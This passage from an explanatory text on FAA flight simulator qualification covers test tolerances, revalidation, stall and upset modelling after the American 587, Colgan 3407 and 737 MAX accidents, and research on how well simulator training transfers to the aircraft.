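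The first crossing is 8% late, which is within the limit. The next cycle is 22.5% too long, so the simulator fails. The fixed allowance of 0.05 seconds does not help, because it is smaller than 20% of 0.80 seconds, which is 0.16 seconds. The sponsor would have to adjust the control system and run the test again.

The height of each swing must also match to within 10% of the largest one, and the simulator must have the same number of significant swings as the aircraft, give or take one. Testers ignore swings smaller than 5% of the original movement. The test covers pitch, roll and yaw, each in take-off, cruise and landing conditions. If the column returns to neutral without swinging past it, the tester times how long it takes to get 90% of the way back, with a tolerance of 10%.

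This test would detect a control system with too much friction or the wrong springiness. But it checks each period separately, so a simulator with a P0 of 0.55 seconds and a P1 of 0.96 seconds would pass both measurements even though each period is as long as the rule allows. A pilot might well notice that such a control is sluggish, which is one reason to have pilots fly the simulator too.

### When the reference is another simulation

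Flight data are expensive and sometimes unavailable for technical reasons. To fill gaps, the FAA may accept data from an *engineering simulator*, which a manufacturer uses to develop aircraft. The simulator must start from a model that flight tests have fully validated, and the FAA must be able to audit it. The manufacturer must also show that the simulator's predictions for earlier changes proved correct in flight. The manufacturer can then use it to predict the effects of modest changes to the aircraft.

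A training simulator must usually match data from an engineering simulator to within 40% of the normal tolerance. A 3-knot tolerance becomes 1.2 knots, and 1.5° of pitch becomes 0.6°. The FAA sets this tighter limit because both simulators run the same model of the aircraft, so their results should be almost identical, with small differences caused by factors such as the processors, the update rate and the order of calculations. A larger difference suggests that someone has copied the model incorrectly, although the FAA may accept it if the sponsor can explain it.

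A close match shows that the training simulator runs the manufacturer's model correctly, but any error in the model will appear in both machines. Evidence that the model is right has to come from the flight tests that support it and the manufacturer's record of successful predictions. This evidence is a good reason to trust the model for a small change to a familiar aircraft, but a weaker one for larger changes.

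### Test points and pilots' judgement

The sponsor knows every objective test in advance, so a developer could tune the model to reproduce the required take-offs, one near maximum weight and one at light weight, and leave it wrong at weights in between. Part 60 forbids programming a simulator so that its model is "correct only at the validation test points".

The rule is necessary, but the listed tests cannot enforce it because they check exactly the points where such a model would be correct. An evaluator is more likely to find the problem by flying under other conditions.

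The results of *subjective tests* depend on a pilot's judgement. Before the FAA's evaluation, a pilot chosen by the sponsor flies all the tasks listed for the simulator's level and confirms that it handles like the aircraft in normal flight. The same pilot or other trained people check the cockpit layout and the aircraft's systems, and the sponsor's representative signs a statement that records any exceptions. An FAA pilot then makes a separate assessment.

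Subjective tests can still set demanding conditions. For a circling approach, the pilot flies at maximum landing weight in the lowest permitted visibility. The pilot must keep part of the airport in sight throughout and line up with a runway at least 90° from the direction of the instrument approach. This tests the handling, the outside view and the weather together, which separate measurements might not do.

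A pilot can notice that an alarm sounds at the wrong time, or that two accurate systems work badly together. But pilots also adapt quickly to small differences and may stop noticing them, and they have trouble remembering precisely how an aircraft felt last week. The first pilot also has limited independence, because that pilot works for or with the company that wants the approval. If the aircraft has not yet been certified, or the company has never operated it, the pilot may be qualified only on another aircraft of similar size and layout. Such a pilot can recognise implausible handling but has no memory of flying the aircraft being simulated.

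### Sound and motion

Level D is the only level with objective sound tests. For a jet, they cover eight steady conditions, from just before engine start to the final approach. The tester compares the simulator's loudness with the aircraft's in 26 frequency bands. The limit is a difference of 5 decibels in each band, but differences of up to 7 decibels are acceptable if they affect no more than two neighbouring bands and the overall pattern is right.

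The comparison covers only normal conditions, so pilots have to judge the sounds of most failures by ear. The FAA may also let the sponsor tune the normal sounds by ear, and the tuned version can then become the reference for later tests. Tuning by ear could correct a poor recording, but those tests would then compare the simulator with someone's judgement of the aircraft's sound.

If a simulator fails the Level D sound tests but meets the Level C standard, the FAA may qualify it at Level C, so the sponsor does not have to abandon a simulator that flies well. The lower level may make little practical difference in the US, because Levels C and D have the same entries in the FAA's task table. However, an airline cannot tell from the label "Level C" whether sound was the only problem.

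Testing motion is harder because a simulator cannot accelerate down a runway. When the simulated aircraft speeds up, the platform moves forward briefly and then tilts nose-up, so that gravity presses the pilot into the seat. The pilot should feel a long acceleration but as little as possible of the tilt, because the real aircraft does not tilt this way.

One test for Level C and D simulators covers this whole process. The tester feeds in smooth, repeated movements at different frequencies and records how the platform responds, including any unwanted movement in other directions. The result reflects the combined effects of the software that translates the aircraft's motion, the machinery that moves the platform and the delay between them.

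The sponsor needs this test only once, for the simulator's initial qualification. The FAA sets no numerical tolerance for it and accepts the manufacturer's own results, along with a statement that the manufacturer used them to tune the motion. A simpler test in later years checks whether the platform's accelerations have stayed within 0.05 g of the original ones. It can reveal worn machinery or altered software, but a platform that moved badly at the start will pass if it still moves the same way. Neither test measures whether motion improves training.

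### From the test guide to the master guide

After a simulator passes, its Statement of Qualification lists the sponsor, the exact aircraft configuration, the qualification level and the qualified tasks. The FAA can approve a departure from its normal standards if the sponsor shows that the departure will not harm the simulator's fidelity. The statement must list any such departure so that users can find out about it.

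The sponsor then adds the results of the tests that the FAA witnessed to the guide, which becomes the *master qualification test guide*. It is the permanent record of what the simulator did when it passed. If the sponsor loses it and doesn't replace it within 30 days, the simulator automatically loses its qualification.

### Testing it again

A simulator can change after it passes, as parts wear and engineers update software. Part 60 therefore has several layers of checks:

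| When | Who | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours before use | Sponsor | A check that the simulator works |
| Four times a year | Sponsor | A share of the objective tests, so that the full set is complete each year |
| Normally every 12 months | FAA | A review of the sponsor's results, about 8 to 15 objective tests, and a flight by an evaluator |
| At any time | FAA | An evaluation without notice |

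The annual FAA evaluation usually takes four hours, with about a third spent on objective tests and the rest on flying a sample of tasks. The evaluation includes 8 to 15 of these tests, about a tenth of the full set, so the FAA relies heavily on results the sponsor collected during the year. An unannounced visit is a useful addition because the sponsor can't prepare for it. If pilots are training when the evaluator arrives, the evaluator watches the session.

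For these retests, the FAA encourages sponsors to plot new results over the ones in the master guide. This makes any change since the simulator first passed easy to see, including a slow drift that might go unnoticed in a comparison with last year's results. There is generally no set tolerance for the difference, and the sponsor and the FAA decide what needs investigation. For sound, however, retest results must not differ from the original by more than 5 decibels in three consecutive bands, or by more than 2 decibels on average. In the FAA's worked example, the largest difference is 3 decibels and the average is 1.1, so the simulator passes. Comparing results this way is good for detecting change, but it doesn't reveal errors that were already present when the simulator first passed.

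The FAA can extend the interval between its own evaluations to as much as 36 months if the sponsor has a strong quality management system. According to *FAA Should Take Steps to Ensure Oversight Efforts Address Increased Workload* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the number of simulators grew more than sixfold between 1990 and 2025, while the FAA's simulator programme staff stayed about the same size. The number of evaluations held roughly steady from 2019 to 2024, as the FAA introduced longer intervals. Visiting reliable sponsors less often makes sense, but the system now depends more on sponsors to find and report their own problems.

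Between inspections, instructors and examiners must record any fault they find. The sponsor normally has 30 days to repair a part that the simulator needs for its qualification. This works well for a dead screen or a broken switch, but it does little about a fault that nobody has noticed, such as a gradual change in how the controls respond.

A simulator also loses its qualification automatically if someone moves it to another location, however close. The FAA then decides whether it needs a full evaluation, a partial one or none. The automatic loss is a sensible precaution because taking a simulator apart can disturb its alignment, and a new building may have different background noise. It makes the sponsor responsible for showing that nothing has changed.

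### Modifications and new data

A sponsor who wants to alter the simulator's handling, motion, outside view or sound must first tell the FAA and the authority that approves the training programme. If neither replies within 21 days, the sponsor may go ahead. The sponsor must still rerun the affected tests and update the master guide, and the FAA can require an evaluation first. The time limit prevents long delays, but it also allows a change to enter service because a busy office did not respond.

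The aircraft may change too, or the manufacturer may learn more about it. A sponsor who learns of new data that may affect performance or handling must tell the FAA within 10 days. Within 45 days, the sponsor must give either a schedule for adding the data to the simulator or a reason for leaving them out. The FAA can order a modification when flight safety requires it, but other known improvements may never reach the simulator.

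The rules for simulated airports are stricter. When an airport opens a new runway, the sponsor has 90 days to add it to the simulator's model of that airport, and 45 days to add new approach lights, unless the FAA grants an extension or accepts that the change does not affect training. This may be partly because a missing runway is obvious and fairly easy to add, whereas new handling data can require rebuilding part of the model and testing it again.

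Simulators for new aircraft types are harder to test, because airlines need trained crews before the first aircraft enters service, but the manufacturer often does not have final data until well afterwards. The FAA can therefore grant *interim qualification* based on predicted data and a limited set of flight tests. The manufacturer should explain its prediction method and show that it has worked before, for instance by comparing its predictions for an earlier model with that model's final data. The early flight tests should include the failures that pilots will have to handle.

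Interim qualification normally lasts two years. The sponsor has to apply for ordinary qualification within 12 months of the release of the final data, and before the two years are up. In the meantime, the simulator has the same status as one with initial qualification.

This is a reasonable compromise, since the alternative might be to train the first crews in an unfamiliar aircraft. But those crews learn from the version of the model supported by the least evidence, when nobody has much experience with the aircraft. The interim rule requires the sponsor to update the simulator but does not mention the pilots who have already trained in it.

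### One level, several standards

When the FAA revises its standards, an existing simulator normally has to meet only the standard it first qualified under. One that qualified before 31 May 2016 does not have to meet the 2016 tests as long as it still meets its original ones, even if it changes hands. A sponsor who had already ordered a simulator when a new standard came out could also ask for an evaluation under the old one, within 24 months.

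An FAA Statement of Qualification certifies a Boeing 737-800 simulator at Level D under the 2008 edition of Part 60, with an expiry date of 30 November 2025. The FAA's *National Simulator Program (NSP)* page lists that edition as superseded. The simulator could therefore remain at Level D for more than nine years after the newer edition took effect.

The difference can affect what pilots see and feel. For example, the 2016 delay limits for Level D are tighter than the 150 milliseconds the FAA allowed in 1980. Some old display systems cannot produce blue light, so the FAA excuses them from showing taxiway edge lights accurately. Other systems do not have to show runway numbers, or have to show them only for the runways used in realistic training flights.

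When the FAA wrote the 2006 rule behind the current eCFR text, commenters' main concerns included existing simulators and the cost of complying. Both concerns are understandable, because a simulator can last for decades and a sponsor might be reluctant to buy one if it had to be rebuilt after every revision. For an old aircraft, the flight data that a new test needs may not exist. Sponsors with suitable data may adopt the newer tests voluntarily, and a simulator out of service for two years or more must meet the current standard before it returns.

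Two Level D simulators can qualify under different tests and tolerances. To compare them, an airline needs to check the edition of the standards and the exceptions listed on each Statement of Qualification, as well as the level.

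## Setting limits where the simulator stops matching the aircraft

A simulator that passes all its tests has matched the aircraft only in the conditions that someone measured. Pilots can fly it well beyond those conditions, and its instruments, motion and outside view will keep working normally. The *validation envelope* is the range of flight conditions in which data support the simulator's model. For upsets and stalls, the most important limits are those on the angles of attack and sideslip.

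The model consists largely of tables. The computer looks up the forces for the current angles, speed and control positions, then works out how the aeroplane would move. It can estimate fairly safely between two measured points, but beyond the last measured point the programmer has to guess, for example by continuing the trend or holding the last value.

Such guesses can go badly wrong in a stall. Lift rises almost steadily with angle of attack until the air stops following the top of the wing, then falls. For example, a hypothetical wing might have a lift coefficient (a measure of how much lift it produces at a given speed) of 1.0 at 10° and 1.4 at 14°. Extending that line gives 1.8 at 18°. But if the wing stalls at 15°, the true figure at 18° might be 1.1, and the simulator would produce over 60% too much lift. It might also miss the sudden roll that follows if one wing stalls before the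 other. A pilot who had never stalled the real aeroplane would have little reason to doubt the simulator.

In 2001 the FAA's simulator programme set no aerodynamic limits on where a simulator was qualified to represent the aircraft, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), the US accident investigators' report on American Airlines flight 587. Airlines that taught extreme manoeuvres had to judge for themselves whether their simulators could support them. Part 60 now distinguishes between conditions supported by flight tests, those supported by wind tunnels or analysis, and those based only on extrapolation.

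### American Airlines 587

On 12 November 2001, an Airbus A300-600 crashed in New York shortly after take-off, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground. It had flown into another airliner's wake, and the first officer responded by pushing the rudder pedals hard one way and then the other several times. The rudder, a hinged surface on the tail fin, swings the nose left or right. The repeated reversals subjected the fin to about twice its design limit load, and it broke off.

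American's training for *upsets*, in which an aeroplane unintentionally reaches an extreme attitude, included a steep roll in the simulator. The instructor told pilots that they were taking off behind a Boeing 747 and warned them about its wake. The simulated aeroplane rolled about 10° one way and then past 90° the other. To make sure it went that far, the software disabled the roll and rudder controls until the bank reached 50° or ten seconds had passed, and restored them over the next 1.3 seconds. The pilots did not know that the controls were disabled, and instructors commonly told them to react quickly.

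The exercise greatly exaggerated the danger to a large airliner. Pilots of such aircraft who reported wake encounters between 1988 and 1999 usually estimated a bank of 30° or less, and none estimated more than 60°.

After the accident, six pilots from the investigation repeated the exercise using four techniques: partial roll control without rudder, and full roll control with no rudder, partial rudder or full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104° and 107° for each technique. Full rudder therefore seemed to do little harm in the simulator, whereas in a real A300 it could cause a large sideslip followed by a violent roll. Six pilots is a small group, but one would expect similar results when the controls have no effect during the first part of the roll.

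The investigators also found a fault in the simulator. At 240 knots, the real aeroplane's pedals should move no more than 7.9°. When the pilots used full rudder in the simulator, the maximum travel ranged from 10.3° to 18.9°. The NTSB traced the difference to software that made the simulated control cables stretch too easily. As a result, pilots could not learn from the simulator how restricted pedal travel would be at high speed.

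The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a letter to the FAA, gave the probable cause as the loss of the fin under loads created by the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". The board listed as contributing factors the design of the A300-600's rudder system, whose pedals needed only light forces and small movements at high speed, and elements of American's upset training. It did not list the simulator's pedal error.

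The board was also cautious about the roll exercise, concluding that it "could have" given the first officer an exaggerated view of wake turbulence and taught control habits that would have surprising effects in flight. A captain's recollection of a 1997 flight gives this some support. The captain said the first officer had responded to wake turbulence with rapid, alternating full rudder, and had then insisted that the airline's course taught this. But this is one colleague's memory of an event several years earlier, and it doesn't separate the effect of the simulator from that of the classroom, where instructors also encouraged pilots to use rudder to help control a roll.

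American Airlines told critics in 1997 that the course did not teach "rudder first" or "rudder only", and its training video warned against using too much rudder. The airline's simulation manager said that the manoeuvres stayed within the simulator's valid data. The main problem was that the exercise switched off the controls whose effects pilots were supposed to learn. If the manager's claim was true, checking only the validation envelope would not have revealed this.

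Others had also doubted the data. In May 1997, a senior manager at American warned colleagues that the simulators were very likely to give pilots false confidence at high angles of attack. In June, Airbus's chief test pilot wrote that training simulators were "particularly inaccurate for large sideslip angles".

Investigators call the result *negative training*, meaning that pilots perform worse in the aircraft than they would have with no training. To reduce that risk, the NTSB suggested that simulators without motion, or even simple computer displays, might be better for making pilots aware of upsets. A cheaper device can be safer if it leaves out a sensation that a more elaborate device would reproduce incorrectly.

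American Airlines kept the simulator but changed the exercise. Instructors now put the simulated aeroplane into an upset, freeze it while they discuss the situation, and then give the pilot control for the recovery. They no longer describe the exercise as a departure behind a heavy jet.

### Colgan Air 3407

On 12 February 2009, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York, when its *stick shaker* vibrated the control column to warn of a stall. The captain should have pushed the column forward but pulled it back, and the aeroplane stalled. The crash killed 50 people. The NTSB determined that the captain's response had led to the stall, according to AIN's trade news report *NTSB* (2010).

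The crew had practised approaches to a stall in the simulator and met the required standard. In these exercises, pilots slowed the aeroplane until the stall warning came, then added power and tried to lose as little height as possible. They knew the warning was coming and were already flying by hand. On the accident flight, the autopilot was on until the warning, and then disconnected.

A switch used in icing conditions had also made the stall warning come early. In simulator trials after the accident, turning it on raised the speed at which the stick shaker started from 125 to 142 knots. Colgan's simulator training had not included that setting.

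The NTSB found that crews had not practised recovering from a full stall, which requires the pilot to lower the nose and accept a loss of height. Training that rewarded pilots for holding their altitude could encourage the wrong response. The Q400 has a *stick pusher*, which moves the column forward to lower the nose if the stall develops, but Colgan did not consistently demonstrate it. One of the airline's check pilots estimated that 75% of the pilots who did see it in the simulator tried to override it.

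These were gaps in the training, and the investigators did not list a simulator fault among the causes of the accident. They also concluded that the crew should have recovered if they had properly applied their training. Practice in full stalls might have helped later in the sequence, but the crew did not need it to respond correctly to the first warning.

Airlines had nevertheless left full stalls out of training partly because the industry doubted that simulators could reproduce them. Staff at the training company believed that the Q400 simulator could handle a flight to the stick pusher followed by a recovery, but Bombardier later said that the pusher's activation after the stall was outside the data it had supplied. An instructor could therefore have taken a crew beyond that data without knowing it.

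An earlier accident provides clearer evidence against a simulator. In December 1996, an Airborne Express DC-8 crashed at Narrows, Virginia, after its crew stalled it during a test flight and did not lower the nose. The NTSB did name the simulator's poor reproduction of stalls as a contributing cause. When the crew had practised stalls in it, the simulated aeroplane sank quickly with its nose high, whereas the real one rolled sharply and pitched down.

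In 1997 the board asked the FAA to have stall models improved as far as practical. The FAA replied two years later that the data would be costly and dangerous to collect and might be inaccurate. Those difficulties were real, but without better models, airlines had to either teach full stalls on a doubtful model or not teach them at all.

### Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser. If pilots switch off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, they have to adjust it by hand with a trim wheel in the cockpit, which can take a lot of force.

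The simulators reproduced that force incorrectly. In May 2019 Boeing said it had corrected the MAX simulator software to make the experience representative "across different flight conditions" (Africanews, *Boeing says it has corrected simulator software of 737 MAX jets*, 2019). It said the changes would improve the simulated forces on the wheel (also reported in The Week, 2019). The wording suggests that the wheel may have felt right in some conditions and wrong in others, a difference that a test at one speed could easily miss.

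IndustryWeek's *Boeing Updates Older 737 Simulators in Wake of Fatal Max Crashes* (2019) reported that research after the crashes found a similar error in simulators for the 737 NG, the previous generation of the aircraft. Pilots who had learned the procedure on the older model would not have felt accurate forces either. Boeing did not say when it first learned of the MAX problem or whether it had told regulators, according to a BSS news report.

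Each simulator had to be corrected. In a list of upgrades, the FAA called for a new version of Boeing's simulation software and a check of the manual trim system's forces and travel. The check uses the general Part 60 requirements for control forces, so the FAA did not need to write a new standard for the trim wheel, but someone had to apply the existing one in the conditions where the wheel mattered.

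Correcting the simulator could make practice more realistic, but it could not stop MCAS from moving the stabiliser in a real aeroplane. The aircraft's fault needed its own remedy. After the first crash, an emergency FAA order gave pilots a procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced that order and required new software in the flight control computers.

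Boeing's admission that the simulators were inaccurate did not establish that the error had contributed to either crash. That would depend on what the crews had practised and whether more realistic practice would have changed their actions. The error was still serious because the emergency procedure relied on pilots being able to turn the wheel.

### The 2016 rule on stalls

In 2010, the year after the Colgan crash, Congress required airlines to train pilots in full stalls and upsets. A 2013 FAA rule required them to do this training in simulators and gave them until March 2019 to comply. But the existing simulator tests mainly checked the speed at which the aeroplane stalled, and covered little of how it handled after the stall warning.

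The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016) set the new technical requirements. The agency explained that poor simulator fidelity, or simulators' inability to support certain training, may have contributed to several accidents, including American 587 and Colgan 3407. This claim is broader and more tentative than the accident investigators' findings, and it covers exercises that crews never did as well as those that simulators reproduced poorly.

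| Training | What the simulator needs |
|---|---|
| Full stalls, including recovery after the stick pusher activates | A model reaching at least 10° beyond the stall angle of attack, measured tests and an expert pilot's evaluation |
| Upsets beyond 25° nose up, 10° nose down or 45° of bank | Checks of a set of recovery manoeuvres against the validation envelope, and feedback for the instructor |
| Engine and airframe icing | A model of how ice affects that aircraft, with tests that demonstrate the effects |
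| Take-off and landing in gusting crosswinds | Realistic gusts that force the pilot to act to stay on the runway |
| Recovery from a bounced landing | The effects of touching down in an abnormal attitude, including a tail strike where relevant |

CAE, a simulator manufacturer, argued that some models should not have to meet the 10° requirement, because a pilot who recovers correctly starts reducing the angle of attack at once. The NTSB replied that the angle typically peaked about 10° beyond the stall in the events it had investigated. The FAA kept the requirement. It noted that the airlines' international association had recommended the same range since 1986, and cited an unpublished NASA simulator study in which 10° was enough to capture most overshoots during recovery.

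The Colgan flight shows what that range would cover:

| Point in the accident | Angle of attack | Beyond the stall |
|---|---|---|
| Stall begins | About 14° | 0° |
| Stick pusher first activates | About 17.5° | About 3.5° |
| First overshoot after the pusher | Up to 24° | Up to 10° |
| Peak, after the captain repeatedly resisted the pusher | About 27° | About 13° |

A model that stopped 10° past the start of the stall would barely cover the first overshoot and would not reach the peak. The FAA pointed out that the peak was only about 10° past the pusher's activation, which would have identified the stall to the pilot. Whether the model covers the peak therefore depends on whether the 10° is measured from the start of the stall or from the pusher's activation. The rule's limit seems reasonable for teaching recovery, since the aeroplane exceeded it only after about 30 seconds of wrong responses.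 It is less suitable for showing pilots what happens if they keep fighting the pusher.

In a Pinnacle Airlines accident in 2004, the stick pusher activated at an angle of attack of about 10.5°, before the wing stalled. The FAA said that a simulator's model of that aircraft would have to cover angles up to at least 20.5°. During the first three pusher activations, the angle swung between about −6° and 14°. It passed 20.5° only just before the fourth, about 11 seconds after the first.

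Some evidence suggested that engineers could build such models. Starting in the late 1990s, NASA and Boeing used wind tunnels to extend the simulator model of a large airliner to higher angles of attack and sideslip. They compared the extended model with data from accidents and from certification flights, which included stalls. According to the NTSB, the extended model reproduced the stall tests reasonably well and the standard training model did not. The NTSB gave no figures for the remaining error.

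Boeing also had several pilots fly a simulator that used a wider range of data. They could typically complete upset exercises without leaving its validated envelope, but the trial did not include recoveries from full stalls. Together these studies are decent evidence that better data improve the model. They did not measure whether pilots trained on it recover better from a real stall.

### Expert pilots where data are scarce

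Few manufacturers will repeatedly stall an airliner in every configuration to supply data for a simulator. The FAA therefore accepts stall models from other companies if the models meet the modelling requirements and satisfy an expert pilot. The pilot flies the simulated stalls and judges whether the warning signs, handling and recovery are right.

Finding such a pilot can be hard, since airline pilots almost never stall their aircraft. The FAA allows exceptions if the sponsor cannot find a suitable pilot. The pilot can also do the evaluation on an engineering simulator, if the sponsor then shows that the training simulator matches it. This makes good use of a rare expert, but any mistake in the pilot's judgement carries over to the training simulator.

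For some older simulators, no flight data exist for stalls in cruise or in a turn. The FAA first proposed measured tests for these stalls too, then dropped the tests but kept the requirements for a model and an expert evaluation. The evaluating pilot's judgement is therefore the main check on the model in those conditions. Practising on such a model seems better than not practising, provided that instructors know which parts of the exercise have weaker support.

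Icing models also rely partly on judgement. The FAA accepts engineering analysis in place of flight data, and an expert pilot may then help fine-tune the analysis. The simulator must reproduce the effects of ice on the particular aircraft it represents. The agency also removed references to added weight from an existing icing test, which makes sense because ice can disrupt airflow over a wing as well as add weight.

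### Upsets and the instructor's display

An exercise needs the special upset qualification if it is meant to take the aeroplane beyond 25° nose up, 10° nose down or 45° of bank. These figures come from an industry training guide and mark where an attitude becomes unusual for an airliner, not where the simulator's data ends. The simulator's model is good in a steep bank at a modest angle of attack, but it may be poor in a stall, even with the wings level.

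For this reason the sponsor has to compare the recovery manoeuvres with the validation envelope. The instructor also needs to know during the exercise whether the simulator is still within its expected fidelity, whether the aeroplane has exceeded its operating limits, and how the pilot is moving the controls. Control inputs matter because a simulated aeroplane may survive handling that would break a real one. An instructor who sees alternating full rudder has a reason to stop and correct the pilot, even if the recovery appeared successful.

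The FAA had also proposed that simulators record sound and video of upset exercises, but dropped this after comments. The agency allows displays other than graphs as long as they give the instructor the required information.

### Older simulators and limits on the certificate

Existing simulators normally keep their original standard, so the FAA issued FSTD Directive No. 2 with the 2016 rule to cover them. Since 12 March 2019, an older simulator has needed additional qualification before pilots can earn credit in it for any of the five kinds of training in the table of requirements. A sponsor that does not offer that training can leave the simulator as it is.

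The FAA estimated that modifying older simulators for the new training would cost $72.7 million, and expected sponsors to recover the money by renting the simulators out. Because only simulators used for that training need the upgrade, operators don't have to pay for a stall model they won't use.

The FAA proposed requiring all new simulators to qualify for full stalls, but the final rule made this optional. An airline planning a stall course has to check that the simulator's Statement of Qualification lists full stall training, because Level D qualification does not guarantee it.

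In Europe, a simulator's certificate can state a limit beside its level. For example, a simulator that has met the standard for Level D, the highest level, may have a certificate marked "no UPRT" (*upset prevention and recovery training*). An airline then has to do its upset training in another simulator.

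## Measuring whether simulator training carries over to the aircraft

Qualification tests check whether a simulator resembles the aircraft. Training credit also assumes that practice in the simulator makes a pilot better at flying the aircraft, an effect researchers call *transfer of training*. The basic way to measure it is to train one group partly in the simulator and a comparable group only in the aircraft, then compare how long each takes to reach the same standard in flight.

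Some studies also need a group that receives no training. Talleur, Bradshaw and colleagues (2003), in *Personal Computer Aviation Training Devices*, studied pilots who were keeping up their instrument skills. They gave 106 pilots a proficiency check, then divided them equally among practice in an aircraft, a flight training device, a trainer based on a personal computer, and no practice. If the three practice groups later did equally well, the devices might be as good as the aircraft, or the pilots' skills might not have faded even without practice. Researchers can tell which by comparing those groups with the pilots who had no practice.

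### The transfer effectiveness ratio

Researchers often express the result as a *transfer effectiveness ratio*:

(aircraft hours needed without the simulator − aircraft hours needed with it) ÷ simulator hours

Suppose students normally need 20 hours in the aircraft to reach a standard, and students who spend 10 hours in a simulator need only 15. The simulator saved 5 aircraft hours, so the ratio of aircraft hours saved to simulator hours is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. On average, each simulator hour replaced half an hour of flying. A negative ratio would mean that students needed more time in the aircraft because of what they had learned in the simulator.

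The ratio usually falls as simulator hours grow. Students quickly pick up what the simulator teaches well, such as the order of steps in a procedure. After that, more of each session repeats things they already know, and the skills they still lack are increasingly ones that they can learn only in the aircraft. The 10 hours in the example might break down like this:

| Simulator hours | Aircraft hours needed | Hours saved | Ratio for all simulator hours | Ratio for the latest 5 hours |
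|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | | |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 15 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 15 | 14.5 | 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.1 |

The fourth column is the *cumulative* ratio and the last is the *incremental* one. A school deciding whether to add another simulator session needs the incremental ratio. At $100 for a simulator hour and $200 for an aircraft hour, the first 5 simulator hours cost $500 and save $800 of flying. The next 5 also cost $500 but save only $200. Over all 10 hours the school breaks even, whereas stopping at 5 would have saved it $300.

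Counting a simulator hour as a full hour towards a licence amounts to assuming a ratio of 1.

However, hours saved are a poor measure for some of the most valuable training. Pilots avoid practising serious engine failures near the ground in an airliner, so there are no aircraft hours to save. For such tasks, researchers have to compare how well pilots perform, usually in another simulator.

### Diminishing returns in a light-aircraft trainer

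The classic measurement of the falling ratio is a University of Illinois study, *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer* (Povenmire and Roscoe, 1972). It randomly assigned beginners on a private pilot course to spend 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a Link GAT-1, a simple ground trainer. They did the rest of their training in a Piper Cherokee, a small single-engine aeroplane. Instructors chose which exercises to teach in the trainer, and when.

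| Trainer hours | Students who passed | Average aircraft hours to pass | Cumulative ratio | Incremental ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 of 20 | 45.4 | | |
| 3 | 13 of 14 | 40.3 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 9 of 14 | 38.6 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 10 of 17 | 37.9 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The first three hours in the trainer saved more than five hours of flying, while the last four saved only about 40 minutes. One plausible reason the early hours saved more time than they took is that an instructor on the ground can repeat an exercise at once, without taxiing or climbing back to altitude.

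At the time, an hour with an instructor cost $16 in the trainer and $22 in the aeroplane. Another trainer hour therefore saved money only if it replaced at least 0.73 hours of flying, and Povenmire and Roscoe estimated that trainer hours stopped saving that much flying between the fourth and fifth. The group averages are consistent with this estimate. If every aircraft hour cost $22, training a successful student cost about $999 with no trainer time, $934 with 3 hours, $962 with 7 and $1,010 with 11.

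The averages cover only students who passed. Those who failed were mostly slow learners who had not flown solo after using most of their instruction. In the 11-hour group, 7 of 17 students failed, compared with 1 of 14 in the 3-hour group. Excluding more slow learners improves a group's average, so the extra hours may have helped even less than the table suggests. But the difference in pass rates could easily be due to chance.

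The exact savings are also somewhat uncertain. The semester's end limited how long students could take to pass, which made the times within each group more alike than they would otherwise have been. Povenmire and Roscoe therefore also estimated when each student's scores reached a fixed standard. The average savings were nearly the same by this measure, but individual students varied so much that differences as large would arise by chance 29% of the time. The falling curve is convincing mainly because it appeared in both measures and makes sense.

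In a 1969 experiment with the same type of trainer, 11 hours in the trainer saved 11 hours of flying, compared with 7.2 on the equivalent measure in the later study. Chance could explain this gap too, but Povenmire and Roscoe pointed out that in 1969 the trainers were new and the instructors liked them. By the later study, the machines often broke down and the instructors had lost patience with them. If these differences affected the results, the ratio of flying hours saved to trainer hours depends on the whole training programme, and a regulator cannot determine it from the device alone.

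By these figures, the US limit of 2.5 simulator hours towards a private certificate looks cautious, because at 7 hours the trainer was still replacing flying almost hour for hour. But the figures come from one trainer at one university, and transfer can vary widely between tasks and courses.

### Low-cost trainers for instrument flying

Experiments give some support to the larger credit that simple devices earn for instrument flying. *Transfer of Training Effectiveness of Personal Computer-Based Aviation Training Devices* (Taylor, Lintern and colleagues, 1997) reports that a commercial PC-based trainer saved flight time, though by varying amounts.

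*Transfer of Training Effectiveness of a Flight Training Device (FTD)* (Taylor, Talleur and colleagues, 2005) reports a later experiment that compared training in a personal computer trainer or a flight training device with training in an aeroplane alone. The researchers recorded how many attempts private pilots needed to meet the standard for each instrument task, and how long they took to complete each lesson and to pass a flight check. Pilots who had practised in either device needed less aeroplane time before their checks than those who had not, but the researchers acknowledged that they had too few pilots to show the benefit convincingly.

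Neither experiment helps much in choosing between the FAA's limits of 10 and 20 hours, because the ratio could be high at 5 hours and close to zero between the tenth and twentieth hours.

### Virtual-reality trainers

A virtual-reality (VR) trainer shows the cockpit and the outside world in a headset. Its supporters hope that feeling more as if they are in the aircraft will help pilots learn to judge space and position, which would make the trainer useful for visual flying as well as procedures.

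*The Effectiveness of Using Virtual Reality Training Environments for Procedural Training* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) reports that a search of several years found no established method for evaluating VR in aviation and no public study with a meaningful sample. The researchers then compared a VR device with a full flight simulator in a refresher course for aircraft maintenance technicians. A technician learning a procedure mainly has to know what to do and in which order, so the comparison has little bearing on whether VR can teach someone to land an aircraft.

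Two other studies look at pilots. *Evaluating the Impact of Virtual Reality-Integrated Flight Training Compared to Traditional Methods* (Gu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared courses with and without VR at a large US university flight school. It measured the outcomes that matter for training credit: the flight hours students needed for a rating and their pass rates in the flight test. The design was quasi-experimental, so the students on the two courses may have differed in other ways. *Enhancing Pilot ‘Mission’ Projection Through a Virtual Reality Flight Simulator* (2026), from the University of New South Wales, used a *quasi-transfer* design, in which the final test takes place in a simulator instead of an aircraft. This makes the conditions easier to control but doesn't test whether the training carries over to the aircraft.

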